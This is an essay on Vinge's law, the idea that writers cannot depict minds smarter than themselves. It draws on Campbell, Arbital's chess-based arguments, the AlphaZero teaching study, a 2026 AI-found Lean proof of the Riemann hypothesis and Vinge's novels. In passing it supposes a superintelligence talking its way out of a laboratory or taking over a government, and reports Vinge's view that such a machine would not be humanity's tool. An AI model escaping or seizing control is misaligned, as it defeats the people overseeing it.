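# Can a writer depict a mind smarter than any human? Vinge's claim and the attempts to get round it

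## The claim that nobody can write a superhuman character

Vinge's law is the claim that a character in a story cannot be much smarter than the author who writes it. It is named after Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American novelist and professor of mathematics who, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, won five Hugo Awards, the best-known prize in science fiction. Any clever character raises the problem a little, but it is worst for a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Human authors wrote all of science fiction's many superintelligences, so if the law holds, each one is at best a human mind made to look more impressive.

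Vinge thought the problem extended well beyond fiction. If we can't work out what a superhuman mind would do, neither novelists nor forecasters can work out what the world would look like once such minds were changing it. He used the term Singularity for the point at which greater-than-human minds appear and forecasting by extrapolation breaks down. The word is now common in discussions of artificial intelligence. Vinge traced the idea to a story he wrote as a teenager and to a rejection letter from the editor who had published that story.

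Writers had been attempting such characters for half a century by then. In a 2025 essay excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang names the usual candidate for the first attempt, J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911). The novel is about a boy with an enormous head whose intellect terrifies educated people.

### "Bookworm, Run!" and Campbell's letter

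Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school, according to Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024). John W. Campbell's magazine *Analog* published it four years later. The hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee whom surgeons have raised to roughly human intelligence and fitted with a wireless link to a large database. Norman accidentally gets access to the United States government's main database, asks for all of it out of curiosity, and soon learns that he has committed a federal crime. He uses what he has learned about the building to escape, identifies the local Soviet spies from scattered facts, and heads for Canada with them. The army catches him near the limit of the link's range.

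Norman has superhuman access to information but is otherwise an ordinary thinker. An author can write such a character by supplying mostly facts, which can be made up. The Alexandrian, a review site, makes a similar point, saying that the odd limitations Vinge placed on his hero and the technology let him approach the incomprehensible part indirectly. The obvious next story, in which a human gets the same link, had no such limitations. A human starts where Norman finished, so the link would take that character beyond the human level.

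Vinge never wrote that sequel. He explained why in a later note to the story, and the discussion site LessWrong reproduces the note from his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. He called the tale of the first amplified human the "important" story, and added that he had once tried something similar and sent it to Campbell. Campbell's reply began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's wording doesn't make clear that Campbell rejected the sequel itself, as retellings often say. Vinge quoted only the opening of the letter, so the note doesn't give Campbell's reasons.

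They probably come from a rule that he had been applying since about 1940. In *Man Beyond Man*, a history of the magazine's writers, Panshin writes that A. E. van Vogt proposed *Slan*, a novel with a mutant superman as its viewpoint character, and Campbell told him that no writer could do this unless he was a superman himself. Van Vogt wrote it anyway, with a hunted nine-year-old as the hero, and about twenty-five years later Campbell told another writer that the book had proved him "100% wrong".

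Twenty-five years later is the mid-1960s, about when Campbell was telling Vinge that nobody could do it. A third letter, to the novelist Clifford Simak, suggests how he held both opinions. Campbell wrote that nobody can portray the superman fully, but a superhuman has to grow up, passing first through stages below and equal to the adult human level. A writer can show those stages so that readers come to trust the character, and keep trusting it at the stage that nobody can show. An amplified adult has no such childhood for the writer to show, which is presumably why Vinge's attempt failed.

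### The argument in steps

Neither man set the argument out. The wording now in use belongs to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, and LessWrong gives his reason along with it: to really know how a much smarter character would think, the author would have to be that smart. In steps:

1. A realistic superhuman character needs particular thoughts and particular choices on the page.
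2. Producing those thoughts and choices takes the ability that the character is supposed to have.
3. The author lacks that ability.
4. So the character fails: what appears on the page is no better than the author's own thinking.

James Wallace Harris, writing on Classics of Science Fiction in 2025, calls Campbell's verdict silly. Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed, and Harris sees no reason why a superior mind should be off limits. He would have writers describe what such a person can perceive and what the person does with it, much as a naturalist describes the senses of a bat or a dog. Here Harris is attacking premise 1, the demand for particular thoughts. But the comparison with space travel is weaker than it looks, because a writer can describe a rocket without being able to build one, but can't spell out a brilliant deduction without coming up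 with it. The writer can instead report only that the deduction happened, which is a good technique but concedes that the writer couldn't have supplied the deduction.

A different objection to premise 2, that producing the thoughts takes the character's ability, is that authors have advantages over their characters. The main one is time, but authors also choose which problems come up. Yudkowsky allows that tricks of this sort can add a limited amount of cleverness, though the author always has to put something in to get it.

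Vinge liked to repeat an objection to his own view that challenges premise 3. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled a friend in robotics who accepted everything he predicted except that it would be unintelligible. The friend said it would be intelligible to somebody "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and he intended to ride it. An author with amplified intelligence would have the ability that premise 3 denies. But this doesn't help today's novelists or their readers. Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that neither he nor his audience was post-human. Even an honest self-portrait by a superintelligence might be useless to us.

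The step to the conclusion depends on the word "realistic". Readers who are no cleverer than the author cannot tell a superhuman choice from one that is merely strange, so a character can convince them without being accurate. That is enough for most novels, but not when somebody treats the story as evidence of how a real superintelligence would act. Readers are also better at catching failures than at confirming successes. There are thousands of them, with more time between them than the author had, and a supposed superintelligence that overlooks something one of them notices in passing has failed by any standard.

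### What the claim covers

A writer might want to depict a superhuman mind's choices, reasoning, inner experience or effects on the world, and the argument above applies to some of these much more than to others.

The claim applies directly to a character's choices. The standard example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict exactly where it would move could play chess as well as it did. Outside fiction, this idea is called Vinge's principle. Reasoning is even harder to write, because the author needs the steps as well as the result. A novelist can copy a winning move from a grandmaster's game but will still be stuck when the character has to explain it.

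Harris takes Campbell's point to be that nobody knows what superintelligence feels like from the inside. But nobody knows what it feels like to be a dog either, and dogs aren't smarter than novelists, so a lack of intelligence isn't what makes inner experience hard to depict. Vinge himself was willing to guess at the experience of superhuman minds, though he didn't have their abilities. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) supposed that strongly superhuman minds would copy and merge pieces of themselves, and that a self might grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand.

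The effects of a superhuman mind are the easiest part to write. An author can write that the machine ended all disease, or that the moon is missing, without knowing how it was done. The claim applies to effects only when the story requires them to be the ones a superintelligence would really have chosen.

People also assert the claim at different strengths, and it is worth keeping them apart:

- Nobody can write a superhuman character at all. Campbell's letter sounds like this. If slight improvements count as superhuman, it is false, and Harris has the counterexamples: the people in Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain* need less sleep and so get more time to learn, and readers have no trouble imagining what follows. Van Vogt's superman was also a matter of degree, in Panshin's reading, somewhere on a rising curve with no final stage.
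- Nobody can write a character much smarter than the author. This is Vinge's law proper, and Kress's sleepless people don't touch it. It is relative to the writer, so a dull author can't manage a brilliant human detective either. How much "much" is, nobody has settled.
- Nobody can describe the world after superhuman minds arrive. Call this opacity. It doesn't follow from Vinge's law alone, since a writer might fail at the mind and still get the broad effects right. It needs the further claim that everything worth describing in that world hangs on choices that people can't anticipate.

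### Faster minds and better minds

Whether extra time is enough for an author to write a superhuman character depends on how the character is superhuman. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", which is human thinking at higher speed, from "strong superhumanity", which is something more. Today these are usually called speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence, and the second means a mind that thinks better thoughts than people can reach.

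To show that speed alone is formidable, Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every 32 seconds of the masters' time, and over the years would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. That estimate seems too long, since three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years inside.

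Vinge used a dog to illustrate the difference between a faster mind and a better one. He thought that a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would not add up to one human insight unless somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He admitted that it was hard to say what strong superhumanity would consist of, and he complained that most speculation about superintelligence was about minds that were only faster.

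Fiction has the same bias for a practical reason. LessWrong reports the novelist Larry Niven's observation that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, but that superhuman characters are still very hard to write. If an author spends thirty days on a puzzle and the character solves it in three seconds, the story depicts a mind some 860,000 times faster than the author's, using only thoughts that a human had. Premise 2 is wrong about speed, because an author would need the character's ability only to produce the thoughts at the character's pace, and the author can take longer. Extra time doesn't help, though, with a thought that no human could produce in any amount of time.

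The two kinds are harder to separate than the dog comparison suggests. With enough time, a person can learn a whole new field and then have thoughts that were out of reach before. Dogs evidently hit a ceiling. The comparison assumes that people have one too, somewhere below a superintelligence, but it can't show whether they do or how far below it is.

### Ways out

In the note to "Bookworm, Run!" Vinge listed what a writer can still do:

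- Keep the superhuman offstage. He gave no example.
- Show superhumans as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*.
- Show them in disguise, as in Campbell's own story "The Idealists".
- Show them senile, which an episode of the television comedy *Quark* did to very funny effect.

Vinge said that Campbell had never mentioned the senile superman to him, which suggests that the rest of the list was Campbell's. Panshin also describes an older method in which the narrator is a baffled but tolerated human, as in Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John*.

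All of these work by avoiding premise 1. The child can't yet think superhuman thoughts and the senile superman no longer can, so an ordinary author can write either. The superhuman in disguise has to behave like the neighbours, and the thoughts of one kept offstage are never shown. These are rather poor answers to Campbell, since he had said only that nobody could write superhuman thinking, and each of them leaves that thinking out.

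Vinge kept adding to the list, in his novels and elsewhere. He told Blaschke that readers of hard science fiction, which tries to respect known science, can often see where the author has added something to keep the world intelligible. Some authors use a disaster that sets technology back, and others forcibly confine the superhuman minds. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the 1993 paper with comments he had added ten years later, Vinge (2013) proposed classifying space adventures by how their authors deal with the plausibility of superhuman machines. He admitted that writers had a "bag of tricks" for denying such machines or keeping them at a safe distance from the plot.

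### From the writer's problem to the forecaster's

The way Vinge had got into this difficulty bothered him. In "Bookworm, Run!" he had only extrapolated from computers and databases, as forecasters do, and had reached a point where that method no longer worked.

Vinge first used the word "singularity" for this in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference, and put it in print in *Omni* magazine the following January. *Singularity*, in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, quotes the passage. Vinge wrote that the prospect already haunted a number of science fiction writers, and that to set a story more than a century ahead "one needs a nuclear war in between", so that progress slows enough for the world to stay intelligible.

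In his 1993 paper, Vinge suggested that hard science fiction writers might have been the first to feel the effect of approaching superhuman intelligence, because they try to tell specific stories about what technology will do. They felt it as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but careful extrapolation now led to it sooner and sooner. Galactic empires began to look post-human, and then even interplanetary ones did. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He said he had only analogies for the months after its arrival, but he did make some negative claims, including that such a machine would not be humankind's tool.

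In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, Vinge supplied the premise that connects the novelist's problem to the forecaster's. He said that after superhuman minds arrive, "the creative impetus would not be from us". If those minds make the inventions and the decisions, a forecaster who wants to know what comes next, like a novelist writing a superhuman character, needs thoughts that only they can have.

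The difficulty of writing a superhuman character does carry over to forecasts as detailed as a novel. But a forecaster can get by with much less detail, and the difficulty doesn't show that a rough forecast must fail. In the note to "Bookworm, Run!", Vinge observed that a bright man like Mark Twain could have predicted television and a dog never could. In the Lightspeed interview, he imagined bringing Twain to the present by time machine and said that Twain would understand it after a day or two of explanation, while no explanation would ever work on a goldfish. The first comparison is about prediction, and the second is about understanding something that already exists. The second claim is much stronger, and the trouble with writing characters gives it little support, because people routinely follow proofs they could never have found.

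The metaphor is also milder than the goldfish comparison. In the same interview, Vinge said that he had a black hole in mind, and that a few types of information do get out of one. When the interviewers asked which fiction had treated the Singularity best, he said the most courageous attempt was probably Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, which follows events from about the 2010s to the 2070s. He noted that by the time the story reaches the 2070s, Stross has stopped claiming that the real Singularity would be anything like it.

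## Chess engines and the Riemann proof: what people can know of a mind that outdoes them

The argument for Vinge's law depends on the premise that producing a superhuman mind's choices requires that mind's ability. Nobody has a superintelligence to test this on, but some machines outdo every human at one thing. Chess has had them since 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2026 an AI did something similar in mathematics. People have been able to learn quite a lot about such machines, though mostly not what a novelist needs to know.

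### Predicting Deep Blue

Vinge's principle is the claim that a weaker mind cannot predict a stronger one's exact choices in a domain too complex for perfect play. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about artificial intelligence, argues for it from chess. You can't play as well as Deep Blue, so you can't predict its every move. If you could, you would play just as well by making those moves yourself.

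The people who built the machine couldn't foresee its moves unaided either, because they had written a program that played better chess than they did. But they knew how it chose its moves, and they knew that it would try to win and not to lose. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives that name to being unsure what a stronger mind will do next while being confident that it will achieve its goal. As the program improves, you can be more confident that you will lose to it, but you can say less about how.

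Vinge wrote that after greater intelligences appear, the world would "pass beyond our understanding". Arbital rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. Deep Blue's programmers are a fair counterexample to that idea, though they had the advantage of knowing exactly what the machine's goal was.

### RandomBlue

It is a bit odd to be confident about how a process will end when every step in it is uncertain, since uncertainty normally accumulates. Arbital explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue.

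Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are twenty legal moves and you have no idea which it will play, you give each one 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with the probabilities you would write down. Your forecast in any given position is therefore the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

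Suppose a game comes down to ten choices, each between a move that keeps the win and a move that loses it. You can't tell which is which, so you give each move a 50% chance. A strong player finds the right move 99% of the time, so the chance of getting all ten right is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.904. For a player who tosses a coin, the chance is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001. You would give any particular sequence of ten moves the same probability, 1 in 1,024, whichever of them was playing, but you should think the strong player about 900 times as likely to win.

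The extra confidence comes from believing that the strong player will go left if left wins and right if right wins. You can believe this without knowing which one wins, but your list of percentages can't express it. Arbital attributes the gap to your limited computing power. Somebody who could work out every consequence would already know the winning move and would give it a probability of 99%. A RandomBlue that drew its moves from that person's list would play as well as the strong player.

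A novelist who asks "what would a genius plausibly do here?" and writes down the answer is filling in RandomBlue's list. Each choice may look like something a superhuman mind would do, but the whole sequence still wouldn't work. It works in the novel because the author also decides who wins. This is probably the clearest account of how Vinge's law limits writers even when they feel they have done a good job.

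### When a surprising move is a good move

You can also learn from being surprised. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect the game to go worse for you than you did a moment ago, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move in the same position, you should expect to win sooner.

Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest. If that move surprises you, it is more likely that you underrated it than that you overrated the move you expected, because it had to beat every other alternative as well. RandomBlue's surprising move was picked at random, so it gives you no reason to raise your low opinion of that move.

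You are relying on what Arbital calls instrumental efficiency. Roughly, a player is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can't reliably spot a better way for it to get what it wants than the one it picks. If you think you have spotted one, that is a reason to suspect you've missed something.

How strongly you should suspect it depends on how good the player is. In the two-move example, suppose you are now 90% sure that the first move wins, but a player who is right 99% of the time chooses the second. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the chance that the second move wins rises from 10% to about 92%. If the player is right only 80% of the time, it rises to about 31%, so the player has still more likely made a mistake. If RandomBlue chose the second move, the chance stays at 10%.

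Readers should interpret strange behaviour as brilliance only when the character has an excellent record. Deep Blue earned its record in games with fixed rules, against people who were trying to beat it. A character in a novel has whatever record the author gives it, and the reader knows that a person chose its moves. When a supposed superintelligence does something that looks stupid, the reader can reasonably conclude that the author overlooked something.

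### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that the chess argument can be made into a general theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, set out to prove that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even when they know its final goals. It is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
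2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false, and nobody can predict those decisions accurately.

The argument establishes less than it seems to. A forecaster who is wrong even once has failed to predict "precisely and consistently", so the proof has no bearing on one who is right 95% of the time. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still predict better than chance. Some of a superhuman player's moves are trivial to predict. If it has only one legal move, for example, it will play that one.

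A more useful version would be that you must fail to predict enough of the important moves to explain why the machine beats you. If you could foresee every move that decided a game, you would win as often as it does. This is fairly good news for a writer, because a superintelligent character can do any number of ordinary things and is difficult to write only when it has to outdo everybody.

A reader commenting on Arbital raised a different objection, that a person could run Deep Blue's program by hand. A program is a long list of simple instructions, so with enough paper, and far more time than anybody has, a person who was bad at chess could work through them and predict every move correctly. Arbital's statement of the principle allows for this, since it only rules out prediction "without machine aid".

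A person who runs Deep Blue's program by hand on paper is a harder case for Yampolskiy's proof, because steps 2 and 3 treat making the same decisions as being equally smart. If time doesn't matter, anyone patient enough to do this is as smart as Deep Blue. If time does matter, the person can predict the machine's moves without being as smart as it is, so there is no contradiction. Yampolskiy could repair the proof by requiring that the prediction come from the person's own understanding and arrive in time to be useful. The repaired proof seems sound, but it doesn't rule out getting the moves another way, such as by asking a chess program. That works only for machines that already exist, so a novelist can't use it to find out what a superintelligence would do.

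Simple games are an exception as well. Any attentive child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence could do no better. Vinge's principle allows for this exception because it covers only domains too complex for perfect play. Yampolskiy's proof, as written, does not. It goes wrong at step 3, because a person can match a superintelligence at noughts and crosses without being as smart.

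Unpredictability also doesn't show that a mind is intelligent. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital on a machine that is less competent than people overall but looks for answers where people don't. Its choices would surprise everyone too. RandomBlue loses at chess even though its moves are hard to predict.

It is sometimes possible to predict a system's overall behaviour without being able to predict each step. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that keep updating by a fixed rule. Some of these have no known shortcut, so the only way to learn what each cell will do is to run the automaton. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a coarser grid could still reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some of them. Nobody knows whether a world run by superintelligences would be predictable in the same way.

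### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Vinge's principle is about predicting a superhuman choice, and leaves open whether people can follow one once they have seen it. Vinge's comparison with a goldfish, which no explanation would help, suggests that they can't. Some evidence on this question comes from AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself.

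AlphaZero's representation of chess overlaps with ours to a surprising degree. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), co-written by the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, found that many human chess concepts had a counterpart inside the network, although it had never seen a human game. The overlap may shrink where the play gets strongest. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its better play.

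In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for chess ideas that people don't have, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

They started from the way AlphaZero looks ahead. In each position it explores many possible continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues compared the network's internal activity along the chosen line with its activity along lines it had rejected, and searched for a simple pattern that was stronger throughout the chosen one. They took such a pattern as a candidate for the idea behind the plan. Most of the candidates were useless, so they applied two filters:

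- **Can it be taught?** They took an early, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the finished one about the positions in question, trained it on examples of the idea, and tested it on new examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Is it new?** They checked whether the pattern was easier to build out of positions from AlphaZero's games than out of positions from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of what remained.

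The first filter also showed that even a machine needs far less training to learn an idea from examples than to discover it. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the weaker network reached a level that would have taken it between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the ideas. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, without any explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

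| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen ideas tested, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because with eight rises, three ties and two falls it can hardly be much below 0.3. Even at 0.3, the average gain would be more than twice the standard error.

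The study had only four players, all with the same kind of training, so it's hard to tell whether they learned these particular ideas or just learned to expect unusual moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it, and they call the study a proof of concept. The players still missed more than half of the puzzles at the end.

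The individual puzzles are arguably better evidence than the totals. In one, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead, and it retreated to e3 when a black pawn moved to h6 to attack it. The pawn's move left Black's king weaker, though the bishop's detour seemed to waste time. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop and came out better, but the same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn on h6.

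A world-class player missed this, but someone who barely knows the rules can follow a one-paragraph explanation of it. Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may not capture everything in an idea, so the explanation may omit some of AlphaZero's reasons for the move, but it still gives the reader a good one. People can evidently recognise at least some good ideas that they couldn't produce, so the goldfish comparison is too pessimistic for chess.

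### The Riemann proof

Mathematics provides a harder case. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. It implies that the prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his account of the work: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

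Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its size as 175,187 files and about 17 million lines.

Nobody had read it through, and within a day people knew that it was right. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, described their checks in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had four criteria:

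- The Lean statement of the hypothesis has to be the real one. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
- The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output file.
- The code has to prove that statement and not some easier one that looks like it. Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
- The proof has to be valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

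Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. One independent program went through the 1,484,729 declarations the results depend on and found no errors.

This works because checking takes much less ability than discovery. Each step in Lean is small enough for a fairly simple program to approve or reject, so people who understand the statement and trust the checkers can be certain of the conclusion without following the argument. Unlike the Lean volunteers, the grandmasters in the chess study had to see the point of a move before they could use it.

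In the first days, people knew very little about why the theorem is true. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a real proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight. They are right that checking an argument isn't the same as understanding it, but the dispute is about what to call a proof, and the hypothesis is true on either definition.

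Most of the proof's 17 million lines seem to have been clutter, so its length is a poor measure of how far beyond us the thinking was. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking. The real figure was about 60,000, and he guessed that most of those pages were unnecessary too. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein found that it proved exactly the same statements and passed every check.

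Shortening a proof doesn't necessarily make it readable. Rubinstein wrote a guide for human readers, with help from several AI systems, and by 22 November the draft had reached 265 pages. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims and proves none of them outright. The Lean code proves what is needed, so the gap is in the explanation. Mathematicians clearly mean to close it. Hundreds of them crowded into the lecture theatre when the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

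Tony Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, which maps the areas of mathematics used in the proof, gives some reason to hope that people will come to understand the proof. Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's, a search much wider than any person could carry out, and reports that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. He adds that he isn't a mathematician and that he generated the map automatically. If he is right, the proof is closer to speed superintelligence than to quality superintelligence, and people could understand all of it given enough time. Even so, a proof that mathematicians had studied for only two weeks can't settle whether some ideas would stay out of reach however long people had.

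The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, instead compares the proof to "move 37", a move in Go with which the program AlphaGo astonished commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol. The two events were about equally shocking. But move 37 was a single stone on a board, and people could start studying it straight away, whereas nobody has yet identified the clever step in the Riemann proof.

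The episode also exposes a weakness in Vingean uncertainty, because we can be confident that a mind will get what it wants only if we know how capable it is. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis, so they knew what a proof would conclude but not how it would get there, as the idea suggests. However, people had badly underestimated Claude's ability to find one. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the most eminent living mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. A panel of forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which include Riemann's, by the end of the year.

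### Finding and borrowing moves

A writer can confidently say that the machine wins every game or proves the Riemann hypothesis. But the writer has to decide the machine's goal and how capable it is, because confidence about the outcome depends on both.

The writer may even be able to leave out the goal. Arbital describes people finding a huge alien machine whose purpose they don't know. They can still infer that somebody very capable built it, because its pipes are made of hard metal that keeps its shape and its superconducting cables carry power with little waste. A novelist could suggest a superhuman builder by describing such a machine, using only details that are good engineering by human standards.

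A writer who shows the moves of a superhuman character has to get them from somewhere. One way is to work them out, as Niven did, by taking months over what the character solves in seconds, but this produces nothing better than a person could have thought of.

A writer can also borrow a character's superhuman answers from something that is able to produce them. A novelist who wants a superhuman chess player can now copy the moves from an engine, and can sometimes explain them, as with the bishop on g5. That character would play better chess than its author, which is an exception to Vinge's law, but a narrow one. There is no engine to consult for how a superintelligence would talk its way out of a laboratory or take over a government, and if one offered an answer, nobody could check it the way Lean checks a proof.

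Even a real superhuman idea may be of no use to a novelist. The bishop move can be explained in a paragraph, but the short version of the Riemann proof runs to 76,000 lines, and until somebody can explain it, a novelist can do little more than report that Claude found it.

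## Vinge's own novels: minds that have left, or are held back

Vinge kept trying to write superhuman characters after Campbell told him to stop. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a blog essay, cites two later attempts, *Grimm's World* (1969) and *True Names* (1981), in which people with enhanced intelligence conquer their worlds or threaten to. According to the essay, he didn't fully accept Campbell's point until his 1983 *Omni* article. After that he mostly used offstage minds, superintelligences that affect the plot but whose thoughts and choices he never shows.

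In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the superhuman minds have gone before the story starts. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), such minds still exist, but the laws of physics stop them from working where most of the story happens.

### An empty Earth

*Marooned in Realtime* depends on the bobble, an invention from Vinge's earlier novel *The Peace War*. A bobble is a mirrored sphere inside which time stops. Nothing outside can harm the people in it, and they don't notice the years going by, so it works as a one-way time machine. Anyone whose bobble bursts after a certain date in the twenty-third century finds the cities in ruins and nobody there.

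One couple, Yelén and Marta Korolev, spend fifty million years collecting these survivors, hoping to gather enough people to restart civilisation. Then somebody tampers with the computers that control the bobbles, and Marta is still outside when everyone else jumps ahead. She grows old and dies alone. Wil Brierson, a policeman who left long before the disappearance, has to find out who did it. He also asks the suspects what they think happened to the rest of humanity.

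The survivors have little evidence. They are fairly sure of the date, because only the people who came out after it found the world empty. The ruins help less, because even the continents have moved in fifty million years. One survivor, Della Lu, has spent most of her nine thousand years exploring the galaxy alone, and found two other civilisations that had vanished in much the same way. That suggests a common cause, but an invader who wipes out young civilisations would fit the evidence almost as well as a Singularity.

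The survivors are the best clue. Those who left earliest, the "low-techs", have roughly the tools of the late twenty-first century. The "high-techs", who left later, have spaceships, practical immortality and thought-controlled machines, and each is better armed than an entire twentieth-century country. Even among the high-techs, a short delay made a great difference. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* describes a group of slightly superhuman people who work out how to distil antimatter from the Sun and build a time machine, and a slightly cleverer group, only two years later, who find these projects boring. A reader commenting on *Murder in deep time* (2009), a review by the novelist Jo Walton, remembered two couples who left a few months apart. The first had spent their life savings on the best equipment available, but the second, who had packed as if for a weekend's camping, were still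 far more powerful. The reader admitted that the details might be wrong.

Ordered by date of departure, the survivors trace a curve of progress that climbs more and more steeply and then stops. Vinge can leave readers to imagine the next point. But the later leavers mostly just have better equipment. They grieve and bear grudges like everybody else, one of them commits a murder, and they need a low-tech policeman to solve it. Vinge gives a fair reason for needing him, since nobody else has any experience of investigating crimes. Still, the people who left closest to the end of the curve show very little of how thinking changes there.

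Lu and Tunç Blumenthal, another late leaver, suspect that humanity became superhuman and left for somewhere more suited to its interests. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* takes this to be Vinge's own preferred answer, though he never commits himself. Vinge's law would have stopped him from showing what the departed were thinking, but a reliable character could still have confirmed that they left. Such a witness is hard to find in this set-up, because anyone inside a bobble missed the event and anyone outside presumably went with the rest. The opacity is unusually strong because the survivors live after the Singularity and can dig through the remains, yet still can't tell what happened.

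The departed all chose to leave, and in fifty million years none of them came back for the people in the bobbles. Vinge gives no reason for this, but the plot depends on it. *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* (Sullivan, 2005), a post to a science fiction newsgroup, reminded people who took the scenario seriously that the disappearance was a plot device. Sullivan thought readers could reasonably doubt both that such a change would be so fast and that it would take everyone.

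### The Zones of Thought

Vinge told Blaschke that he liked both hard science fiction and stories with the grand sweep of Olaf Stapledon's, but found them hard to combine because any realistic interstellar empire now looked post-human. He got round this with the Zones of Thought, which he called a "gimmick". *A Fire Upon the Deep* made the Zones famous, but Brown (2017), in *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, recalls first meeting them in a 1988 story, "The Blabber".

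In these books the laws of physics vary with distance from the centre of the galaxy, and how intelligent anything can be varies with them:

| Zone | Where it lies | What can exist there |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | The galactic core | Only minimal intelligence |
| Slow Zone | Around the core, including Earth | Human minds, but no true AI and nothing faster than light |
| Beyond | Farther out | Human-level AI, anti-gravity, ships faster than light |
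| Transcend | The outermost region | Superhuman minds, known as Powers |

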